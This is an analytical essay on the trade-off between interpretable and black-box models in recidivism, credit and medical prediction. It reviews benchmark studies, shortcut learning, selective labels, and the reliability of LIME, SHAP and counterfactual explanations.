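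Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, compared newer methods with two tools that courts already use. One was COMPAS. The other was the Arnold Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a published points system that judges in several states consult before trial. The researchers had 1,954 people from Broward County, Florida, and 250,778 records from Kentucky. They predicted six kinds of new offence over six months and over two years. In Kentucky they counted only charges that led to a conviction, while in Broward they counted any charge, so a model's two scores aren't comparable with each other. These are the AUCs for any new offence within two years:

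| Model | Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees, black box) | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.658 | 0.753 |
| Logistic regression with many features | 0.670 | 0.745 |
| EBM | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| CART tree | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| RiskSLIM scoring system | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| Arnold PSA | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | not available |

In Broward, neither black box beat the EBM on this outcome. Across all 12 outcomes there, the better of the two black boxes scored higher than the best readable model on five, lower on five and the same on two. Scores varied by 0.02 or more between test samples, so few of these differences are meaningful. Logistic regression scored highest in the table. Wang and colleagues count it as non-interpretable because it may have many terms, but it is still a single weighted sum, and many people would find it easier to read than an EBM.

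Kentucky has about 128 times as many cases, and XGBoost came first there on all 12 outcomes, leading the best readable model by 0.004 to 0.015. Wang and colleagues conclude that the readable models did "approximately as well", which fairly describes the size of the gap. But XGBoost is unlikely to have led on every outcome by luck, and its lead fits the point that more data lets an analyst use a more complicated model. The EBM may have been at a slight disadvantage, because it took so long to train that the researchers tried only one group of settings.

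Most of the accuracy lost in Kentucky came from making the model as short as the RiskSLIM card. In predicting any new offence within two years, replacing the card with the EBM would correctly rank 43 more of every 1,000 pairs of people, and replacing the EBM with XGBoost would correctly rank about 8 more. The card gives one point each for having at least two, at least three and at least five prior arrests that led to a conviction. Everyone therefore gets one of four risk estimates, from 12 to 73 percent, and a man with two such arrests gets the same estimate at 20 as at 60. Many pairs tie as a result, and a tie counts as half a correct ranking.

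The comparisons with existing tools are harder to interpret. The EBM beat the PSA by 0.040 in Kentucky and COMPAS by 0.033 in Broward, but some of its advantage may come from training on local data. The PSA's developers used 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, and COMPAS seems to have been designed for people on parole. The EBM used only criminal history, age and similar records. COMPAS also uses answers about subjects such as work and education, but nothing in the result suggests that the extra questions helped.

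However, a black box is most useful when there are complicated patterns to find, and datasets with so few features may contain few of them. A court with much richer records might see a larger gap in accuracy.

### Predicting who will repay

The home-equity applications that FICO released in 2018 are the best-known test in credit. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers of the competition wanted explanations of black boxes because they thought no model of these data could be both interpretable and accurate. The additive model that Chen and colleagues built reached an average AUC of 0.806, and ordinary logistic regression reached 0.801. The best black box, a support vector machine with curved boundaries, reached 0.799, followed by an eight-layer neural network at 0.792 and boosted trees at 0.789.

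The scores varied by about 0.025 across ten test samples, so the result is better read as a tie than a win for the additive model. Much shorter models also performed about as well. Rudin and colleagues found a decision tree with seven end points that was right about 72 percent of the time, compared with 72.7 percent for the best black box. An additive model with 11 features and no pairwise terms had an AUC of 0.790.

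These models used the features differently. To test how much a model depends on a feature, the researchers shuffled that feature's values among the applicants and measured how much the loss rose. For boosted trees, shuffling the External Risk Estimate raised the loss by 18 percent. For logistic regression, it changed the loss by only 2 percent, while shuffling the share of available revolving credit in use raised the loss by 23 percent. The same applicant could therefore receive different reasons for a decision from two lenders whose models are equally accurate.

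Results from this one small dataset may not generalise far, and Rudin and colleagues note that its applicants seem to be an unusually difficult group with a high risk of default. On the much larger dataset that Blattner and colleagues used, a very simple regression performed much worse than the black box, but they did not report results for an additive model. The two studies therefore do not show how much accuracy a lender with hundreds of features would lose by using a good readable model.

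Rudin also co-wrote both recidivism studies and the FICO comparison. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but a researcher who favors interpretable models has good reason to tune them carefully, so it matters whether other groups get the same results.

### General benchmarks

According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), an early comparison by the statistician David Hand found that simple models often achieved more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones across a widely used public collection of datasets. Subtracting 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, from each model's AUC puts later results on a similar scale. By this measure, the Kentucky EBM kept 97 percent of XGBoost's advantage over guessing, and the RiskSLIM card kept 80 percent.

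Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 datasets. They searched widely for each model's best settings, which took 68,500 runs. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data. This is good evidence against the belief that only a black box can be accurate. But there could still be a trade-off on some of the datasets, and a lender needs to know whether there is one on her own data.

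Selbæk and Hammer found a gap of 0.017 in average AUC between black boxes and an additive model, somewhat larger than the gap in Kentucky. They fitted the additive model as a baseline in a study of explanation methods, so they had no obvious stake in how well it performed. By the measure above, it kept 96 percent of the black boxes' advantage over guessing. The models' average AUCs of about 0.9 suggest that the datasets were less noisy than recidivism data, and the theory gives less reason to expect a tie on less noisy data.

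*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of interpretable models, tested 16 methods on 216 datasets. It included no black-box models, so it does not show how much accuracy interpretable models give up. For predicting quantities, such as prices, EBMs and one other method usually ranked highest. For classification, the study tested seven methods on 79 datasets and found no stable ranking. The researchers also could not reliably predict the best method from properties of the data, such as its size and class balance. An institution that wants an interpretable classifier therefore has to try several. Billa and colleagues add that methods that search for very compact models take significantly longer to train.

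As of late 2026, tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance, lead the public leaderboards TabArena and Beyond Arena, while linear models rank near the bottom. These results seriously challenge the idea that neural networks have nothing to offer on tabular data. The low rank of linear models is weaker evidence against explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which can fit curves that a straight line misses.

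The rankings also exaggerate small differences. Elo ratings, which come from chess, depend on how often one competitor beats another. If a model is *d* points ahead, its expected chance of winning is

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A model that beats another on 10 of 11 datasets, or about 91 percent, will be about 400 Elo points ahead whether it wins each time by 0.001 in AUC or by 0.1. In Kentucky, XGBoost beat the best readable model 12 times out of 12, which would give it a large Elo lead even though the largest gap was 0.015. Few of the datasets behind these leaderboards involve decisions about people, so a bank or court should look at the scores on the datasets closest to its own.

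AUC averages performance over every possible threshold, so two models with the same AUC can perform differently at the threshold a court uses. Zeng and colleagues point out that a sentencing model should produce few false positives, while a screening model should catch most of the people at risk. An institution choosing between models should compare their false positives and false negatives at the threshold it will use.

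Benchmarks may also underrate readable models. They give every method the same fixed data, so they can't measure the benefit when people who understand a model help to find problems in its data. From 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City from dispatchers' notes and cable records, some of which dated from the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. She writes that the power engineers could understand the simpler model, and that their comments helped her team to find problems in the data and improve the model's accuracy. This is one researcher's experience, without a comparison group, and a team with a black box can also clean its data.

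### Sending only the hard cases to a black box

An institution can use both kinds of model in a hybrid system, where an interpretable model handles the cases it can classify with high confidence and a black box handles the rest. A lender might let a scoring system decide whenever the estimated risk of default is below 10 percent or above 40 percent, and use a black box for applicants in between. Most applicants would then get a decision that they could check.

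How much accuracy this recovers depends on why the interpretable model's predictions were uncertain. If its few features missed a pattern, the black box may capture it. If the outcome is noisy, the black box's predictions will be uncertain for the same people. The lender can test this by comparing the two models on the middle group alone. If they do equally well there, she doesn't need the black box.

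A hybrid can also divide people unequally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 applicants have long credit histories and 1,000 have short ones. The readable model has plenty of evidence about the first group and is confident about 850 of them. The estimates for the second group cluster in the middle, and it is confident about only 550:

| | Readable decision | Black-box decision |
|---|---|---|
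| Long credit history | 850 | 150 |
| Short credit history | 550 | 450 |
| Everyone | 1,400 | 600 |

The lender could truthfully report that 70 percent of applicants get a readable decision, but the figure is 85 percent for applicants with long credit histories and 55 percent for those with short ones. If young people and recent immigrants tend to have short histories, they would most often be left without reasons they could check. The lender could even out the rates by setting different confidence limits for the two groups, but the readable model would then decide more cases in which its confidence is low.

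## When does a pattern learned from past cases fail the person being judged?

A classifier finds features that went together with an outcome in past cases and uses them to predict the outcome in new ones. It does not record why they went together. If the reason was good medical care, heavy policing or a careful loan officer, the prediction can be wrong for someone the reason does not apply to. Ordinary accuracy tests often miss this because the test cases come from the same records as the training cases and contain the same patterns.

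### Shortcuts

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe how one method learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the care that had lowered their risk.

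The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers were sure that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. They still chose logistic regression to use with patients because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk.

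Caruana and his co-authors later fitted a GAM with pairwise terms to records of 14,199 of these patients. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest. The plots showed the asthma effect, and also that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which the original researchers had not noticed. An analyst can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. But the analyst can't learn from the records how much to raise it, because most of the asthmatics in them received intensive care.

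A lender could make the same mistake if it had given struggling borrowers extra help. Those borrowers might have repaid unusually well, and a model trained on their records would rate the next struggling borrower as safe even if she got no help.

Some shortcuts work only in the place where the model learned them. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34 percent of the images from Mount Sinai in New York had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from a third system in Indiana. Much of the higher score could have come from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking every Mount Sinai image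 above every NIH image gave an AUC of 0.861, and a network trained to identify the hospital did so correctly for more than 99.9 percent of these images.

The researchers then varied the strength of the shortcut. When 5 percent of the images from Mount Sinai and 5 percent of those from the NIH showed pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 at those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

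Rudin writes that this network used the word "portable", which appears on X-rays taken at the bedside with a mobile machine, but the evidence for that is weaker. The published study mentions portable scanners only as something a network could exploit. Zech's blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* shows heat maps with positive weight on the label, but the NIH data did not record which X-rays were portable, so he could not fully test how much it mattered. He adds that doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for patients too ill to leave their beds. A network using this shortcut might therefore do well in a test at a new hospital, while giving the doctor only information she already had when she ordered the X-ray.

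### Arrest in place of crime

A model can also predict the wrong thing accurately. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but their records contain only arrests, charges and convictions. Rudin labels the output of the three-rule CORELS list "predict arrest", which is more precise than "predict reoffending".

Suppose that 30 percent of the people released into each of two neighbourhoods reoffend. Police arrest two-thirds of the reoffenders in the neighbourhood they patrol heavily and one-third in the other, so the arrest rates are 20 and 10 percent. If a model trained on these arrests uses neighbourhood as an input, it will rate people from the heavily patrolled one as twice as risky. Leaving neighbourhood out may not help much, because heavy patrols also give people longer arrest records. Testing the model on more arrest data would seem to confirm its ratings, because that data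 reflects the same difference in patrols.

The same problem affects the error rates of tools such as COMPAS. A "false positive" in the Broward County data is a person with no new charge, but that person may have committed an undetected crime. The gap between recorded and actual crime is probably smaller for homicide than for drug possession, because drug arrests depend more on where police look.

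Medical labels can be proxies too. For the Mount Sinai X-rays, software read the radiologists' reports and counted an image as positive if its report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Zech and colleagues think this generous labelling may explain part of the difference between the hospitals.

### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

FICO's home-equity data show whether borrowers fell behind, but only for people who got an account. The recidivism records that Zeng, Ustun and Rudin used cover only prisoners the states released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine whose outcomes are known.

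Suppose a lender has accepted only those self-employed applicants whose business accounts impressed a loan officer. If she chose well, few of them defaulted, and a model trained on these loans will rate self-employed people in general as safe unless the files record her impression. If she refused every self-employed applicant, the training data contain no repayment records for the group. The model may give them a poor score, and if they are refused loans as a result, there will be no repayments to correct it.

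The lender could learn more by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse. But if a good loan earns $1,000 and a bad one loses $9,000, lending to 25 such people, 14 of whom default, would cost it $115,000. A court could hardly release defendants whom it considers dangerous just to improve its data. Caruana and his colleagues point out that randomising patients' care to get better data is usually unethical as well.

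### The broken leg

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl described a formula that gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema on a particular night. Nobody would trust that prediction after learning that the professor had just broken his leg, but the formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare.

A loan applicant might have a signed contract for a much better job that starts on Monday. An interpretable model at least lets the loan officer see that such a fact is missing, as Rudin argues about the seriousness of a crime. If the fact changes an existing feature, as when a borrower paid off a debt yesterday, the officer can look up the new points and recalculate the score. If the model has no feature for the fact, as with the job contract, she can see that the model leaves it out but not how much it should change the estimate. The applicant can also cite the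 omission in an appeal.

Meehl thought that formulas generally predicted at least as well as experts did, and he was not arguing that officials should override them freely. An official who treats every case as an exception like the broken leg will lose much of the formula's accuracy.

### Can people find these faults by reading the model?

The asthma case is good evidence that they sometimes can. The same GAM also had a strangely shaped curve for heart rate. The researchers looked into it and found that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because hospital staff had recorded every normal reading as zero.

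Data scientists report similar experiences in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which describes trials of GAM Changer, a tool for editing the curves of a GAM. All the participants had seen counterintuitive patterns in their own models, and many had been told to fix them, partly because strange patterns can produce explanations that make no sense to loan applicants. One participant removed features whose curves seemed wrong to experts in the field. Another had built software that smoothed curves automatically. Smoothing the heart-rate curve, though, would have hidden the clue to the missing readings.

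Readers mostly notice patterns that conflict with what they already know. Doctors know that asthma is dangerous, so the asthma curve stood out to them. A curve on which risk rises with prior arrests looks sensible even if heavy policing produced part of the rise, and no curve shows which applicants the lender refused. A model can also be too large to read in full. Caruana's team built a model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms, and they examined its predictions for three patients instead of trying to read all of it.

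Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which people misused and over-trusted interpretability tools and could not use them to judge the data or the model accurately. Data scientists have made these mistakes with both GAM plots and explanations of black boxes.

Rudin claims that the "portable" problem would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model". An experiment casts doubt on the claim about explainable models. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to rely on planted shortcuts, such as a tag in the image. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

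Participants who had not been warned about shortcuts gave a faulty model a median rating of 3 with each of three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation. The explanations made people warier, but not enough to reject the model. Even among participants who had been warned, only those using one method rejected it, with a median rating of 2. That method measures how much a network relies on a concept the user names, so the user must already suspect the right concept. In an earlier experiment with 54 people, reported in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), participants relied mainly on a model's predictions to decide whether it was defective, even when they had explanations.

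Both experiments used neural networks, and the 2022 one tested only images, so people might do better with an additive model of loan data. Researchers may also find better ways to inspect black boxes. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on simple artificial tasks. Several rules fitted the training data perfectly but gave different answers on new kinds of data. Patterns inside each network predicted which rule it would follow. Nobody has shown that this works for a credit model, but the result weakens the idea that only a readable model lets people foresee such failures.

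### Do readable models hold up better when conditions change?

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model learned from and those it is used on, as when a lender trains a model during a boom and uses it in a recession. Some researchers expect interpretable models to perform better under such a shift because they are simpler and so less likely to learn accidental patterns.

Billa and colleagues tested interpretable models on data that differed from the training data. For classification, they changed the share of positive cases in the test data, so a dataset with 20 percent positive cases could have up to 40 percent in testing. No clear ranking emerged, as was also true without the change. For predicting quantities, they left a quarter of the range of outcomes out of training and tested each model on that quarter. EBMs stayed near the top, while decision trees fell in the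 ranking. These results compare interpretable models only with one another.

In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built a GAM with smooth curves and pairwise terms and compared it with a black box, LightGBM, which uses boosted trees. They used an algorithm to find a region of each dataset that was hard to predict from the remaining cases, then left that region out of the training data and tested the models on it. They measured performance by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. In predicting the strength of concrete, the GAM's *R*² fell by 0.19 and LightGBM's by 0.46.

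The GAM's *R*² fell less on 18 of the 22 datasets in the final comparison. On average it fell by 0.25 less, but two datasets account for more than half of that advantage, and the median difference was about 0.12. This is evidence for interpretable models, but it's only indirect evidence about decisions in a court or a bank, because all 22 tasks were to predict quantities rather than classes, and the comparison excluded datasets on which both models failed.

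The advantage may also come more from smoothness than from readability. A smooth curve can continue a trend across a gap in the data, while a tree gives the same value across the whole gap. EBMs consist of trees, so they might not share the benefit. The new GAM is not especially readable, because it includes a map for every pair of features, which would mean 253 maps for FICO's 23 features.

Most importantly, the test only removed part of the data and did not change the relationship between features and outcome. The asthma and hospital shortcuts fail because that relationship changes. A GAM can learn such a shortcut as easily as a black box can. A readable fraud model in Amsterdam also did worse in its pilot than in earlier tests.

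### Would a model trained on broader data transfer better?

Defenders of large models can reply that more varied data would fix a narrow pattern. The X-ray study gives them some support. On the Indiana images, the network trained on both hospital systems had an AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained on only one. However, only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, so these differences may be due to chance.

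Tabular foundation models take this idea much further by training on huge numbers of tables. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of them on home-equity credit, childhood lead exposure and voter turnout. To predict turnout in the South, the models received examples from the rest of the United States. AUC generally fell, by up to 0.06, when the models were tested on a different population from the one in their examples. The drop was smallest for turnout and largest for lead exposure, where the populations differed in household poverty.

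The models that Loza and colleagues class as trained on real tables scored slightly higher after the shift than those trained on artificial ones, but their scores did not fall any less. This comparison is shaky because the paper also describes one of the "real" models, TabFM, as trained on artificial tables. More clearly, models that scored higher before the shift tended to score higher after it. A bank might therefore still get better predictions from a large model in a recession, even if its accuracy fell as much as a simpler model's. The study included no interpretable models, so it does not show whether this would happen.

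A readable model could also use broad knowledge. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) proposes using a language model to set a starting belief about the weight of each feature when the training data do not represent the population. If a lender had few records of borrowers with missed payments, the starting belief could be that missed payments raise the risk. An analyst could read that belief and change it before the model scored anyone.

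## How are reasons drawn from a black box, and can they be trusted?

A lender can learn a lot about a black box by changing an applicant's details and running the model again. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, three common kinds of post-hoc explanation, work this way. Each describes something different about the same decision, so the reasons they give can seem to conflict.

Take an invented model that estimates the risk of default from two facts about a person:

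| | Low card use | High card use |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Missed payment | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A missed payment or high card use alone adds 0.1 to an applicant's risk, but the two together add 0.6. The lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.25. An applicant with both has a risk of 0.7, compared with 0.1 if she had neither, and she wants to know why the lender refused her.

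### LIME: a simple fit around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that imitates the black box only for inputs close to the case being explained.

1. Make many altered copies of the case by removing or changing some of its features at random.
2. Run the black box on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight of e^(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original. The analyst chooses σ, which controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
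4. Fit a weighted sum of a few features, *g*, to the black box's outputs, *f*, by minimising the total of weight × (*f* − *g*)² over all the copies.

The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. In the example, only four records are possible. If all four have equal weight, each of the applicant's two factors gets a coefficient of 0.3. If a record's weight is divided by ten for each factor that differs from hers, each coefficient rises to 0.46. Only σ differs between the two cases; the model and the applicant are the same.

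The second fit is accurate close to the applicant. It estimates her own risk at 0.70 and the risk of a person with one factor at 0.23, but it gives a person with neither factor an impossible risk of −0.23. Ribeiro and his co-authors warn that if a model is highly nonlinear even near the case, no weighted sum may describe it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the fit matches the copies and showing the user the result. The copies are also random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting a LIME explanation introduces its own uncertainty.

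LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94 percent of new messages correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

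### Shapley values and SHAP: dividing up a score

In the 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to features and called their method SHAP. It starts from a reference person, such as a typical approved applicant, and switches that person's features to the applicant's values one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when it switches, averaged over every possible order:

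φⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *p* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that excludes *j*. The term *v*(*S*) is the output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference person's. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* switch before *j*.

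Suppose the reference person has neither factor, so their risk is 0.1. If we add the missed payment first, the risk rises to 0.2, and adding high card use then raises it to 0.7. In the other order, card use adds 0.1 and the missed payment adds 0.5. Each factor's average contribution is (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3.

Now suppose the reference person has a missed payment but low card use. Both people have a missed payment, so switching it changes nothing and it gets 0. High card use gets the whole difference of 0.5. SHAP usually averages over many reference people. If half of them had neither factor and half had only a missed payment, card use would get 0.4 and the missed payment 0.15.

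Shapley values always add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the reference's. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the output has this property and two other desirable ones. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists these as missingness (an absent feature gets nothing) and consistency (a feature's share never shrinks because its effect has grown). The proof does not cover the choice of reference, and *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that shares can add up exactly even when the reference is inappropriate.

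Exact calculation soon requires a lot of computation as features are added. Two features have four combinations, but the 23 features in FICO's home-equity data have about 8.4 million. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample. The 2026 credit study instead put its features into six groups, which needed only 64 runs of the model for each reference person. This made the reasons vaguer, because an applicant who sees a large share for "revolving credit" cannot tell whether the trouble was high use, a high balance or a low limit. Mixing two people's records can also create a record of someone who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with a 15-year credit history, and the model's output for that record still affects the explanation.

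### Counterfactuals: the nearest case with a different outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different. The lender searches for the record *x*′ that

minimises the distance *d*(*x*, *x*′), subject to *f*(*x*′) ≤ threshold

where *x* is the applicant's real record. In the example, removing the missed payment brings her risk to 0.2, which is below the threshold of 0.25, and so does lowering her card use. If both changes count as equally far, there are two nearest cases, and the lender may report either or both. With more realistic features, someone has to decide whether paying off $2,000 is a smaller change than spending six more months in a job.

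Anyone who can run the model on the altered record can check whether a counterfactual explanation is true. But the explanation describes only one alteration and omits others that would also have changed the model's decision.

The applicant could therefore receive any of these explanations:

| Explanation | Missed payment | High card use |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with a person who has neither | 0.3 | 0.3 |
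| Shapley values, compared with a person who has only a missed payment | 0 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual | without it, risk is 0.2 | without it, risk is 0.2 |

All three are true, but if she saw only the second row, she would probably conclude that her missed payment had not mattered, when the lender would have accepted her without it. A lender that preferred not to discuss a feature could choose a reference person who shares it with the applicant.

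### How often do the methods disagree?

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed on whether bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal or against it.

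The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on two datasets about people. One covered 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 features each. The other covered 4,937 defendants, with seven features each, and the models predicted whether COMPAS had rated a defendant high or low risk. When the model was a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more about the German applicants, perhaps because there were more features to rank. They also disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression.

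Some of this disagreement is harmless. Four of the six methods use the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as a feature changes. Two report roughly the gradient itself, and the other two also take the feature's value into account. The methods within each pair agreed closely with each other but not with those in the other pair. Both kinds of result may be right, because a feature can have a large effect on a score even when a small further change in it would do nothing.

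More worryingly, users had no good way to choose between explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations of the COMPAS model and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

The same problem appears in newer work on credit. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important features. Two random lists of ten from the 17 features would share about six, so the agreement is only modest. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that their explanations agree more. That would spare users some confusion, but methods that agree can still leave out the same thing.

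### Can a test pick out the faithful explanation?

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually computed. Researchers have proposed many measures of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score falls when the features named in the explanation are removed, and sufficiency measures how much of the score remains when only those features are kept. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

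Their credit example shows how the two can conflict. A short credit history and high card use add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. A late debt adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record. Suppose the lender can name only one reason:

| Reason named | Score lost if it is removed | Score left if only it is kept |
|---|---|---|
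| High card use | 4 | 0 |
| Late debt | 3 | 3 |

High card use is the better reason by comprehensiveness, and the late debt is the better one by sufficiency.

The choice matters because US lenders must state their main reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by Shapley value, and the bank later applied for a patent on the method. In this example, the late debt gets 3, the inquiries get 2.5, and the short history and high card use get 2 each. A notice with two reasons would name the late debt and the inquiries. If the card-use figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, although correcting it would lower her score by more than correcting either item on the notice.

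Ranking features by the effect of removing each one alone can miss features that matter. Some models add a penalty if either of two faults is present. If a person has both, removing one changes nothing, so neither would seem to matter. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender has to justify its choice of method by the purpose of the notice.

They are firmer about the reference person, who they argue should be close to the approval threshold, since the applicant wants to know why she fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers allowed for this, but their illustration used a profile better than that of most applicants on every feature. Even among people near the threshold, the explanation can depend on which one is chosen as the reference. In the two-factor example, a person with only a missed payment and a person with only high card use both have a risk of 0.2. If an applicant with both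 problems is compared with the first person, all the blame falls on card use, and if she is compared with the second, it falls on the missed payment.

Some measures of faithfulness are unreliable. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether each measure gave the original a better score than the damaged version. One established measure, faithfulness correlation, did so 98 percent of the time. Another, infidelity, usually did so when the damage was added noise, but only 35 percent of the time when the researchers shuffled an explanation so that it matched effects to the wrong feature values. An auditor who used infidelity could therefore approve a worthless explanation.

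### Correlated features

Income and the ratio of debt to income carry much of the same information about a borrower. A lender that retrains its model may find that the new version relies more on one and the old version more on the other, with no difference in accuracy. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

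- It is faithful, so it follows the model that the lender actually uses.
- It is stable, so it stays the same after retraining.
- It is complete, so it always puts one feature above the other.

If one model relies more on income and an equally good one relies more on debt, a faithful and complete ranking has to change when the lender switches models, so it isn't stable. Caraker and colleagues checked this proof by computer and also found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

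In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), which used data on credit card defaults in Taiwan, the strongest and weakest features kept similar ranks across different models, while the ranks of those in the middle varied more. A refusal notice that lists several reasons could easily include some of these middle features.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when two features are too close to separate. This is a sensible way to learn which features matter in the data. It is less useful to a refused applicant, because only one model refused her. If that model relied on her income, income is the right reason, even if next month's version would have relied on her debt. Retraining can also change a readable model's reasons, so this theorem does not favor readable models. It does mean an applicant should not take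 a reason as a settled fact about her finances.

### Does an attribution tell her what to change?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large family of methods that includes SHAP, a positive attribution does not reliably show that reducing a feature would lower the predicted risk. People often read attributions as advice of this kind, but if card use added 0.3 to someone's predicted risk, using the card less might not lower it.

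The problem arises even in a model with a single feature. Suppose that the average risk over all reference people is 0.3, and that an applicant who uses 60 percent of her card limit also has a risk of 0.3. Her attribution for card use is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. An attribution of zero means only that her risk equals the average. The risk curve could be flat at 60 percent, or it could be rising or falling steeply there.

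The theorem covers methods with two properties. They must be complete, which here means that the attributions add up to the difference between the person's output and the average reference output. They must also be linear, which means that when a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if the model can be flexible enough, any attribution is compatible with any behaviour near the applicant, because the model can make up the difference somewhere far from her. For any rule that uses only the attribution to tell a rising curve from a falling one,

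specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the rule is guaranteed to recognise each of the two kinds of curve. If the guaranteed rate is 80 percent for one kind, it is at most 20 percent for the other. A person could do equally well by guessing without the model.

That is a worst case, and models trained on real data might behave better. The researchers therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They moved features up and down by as much as 10 percent of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted which direction raised the output. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but nobody could have known in advance when they would.

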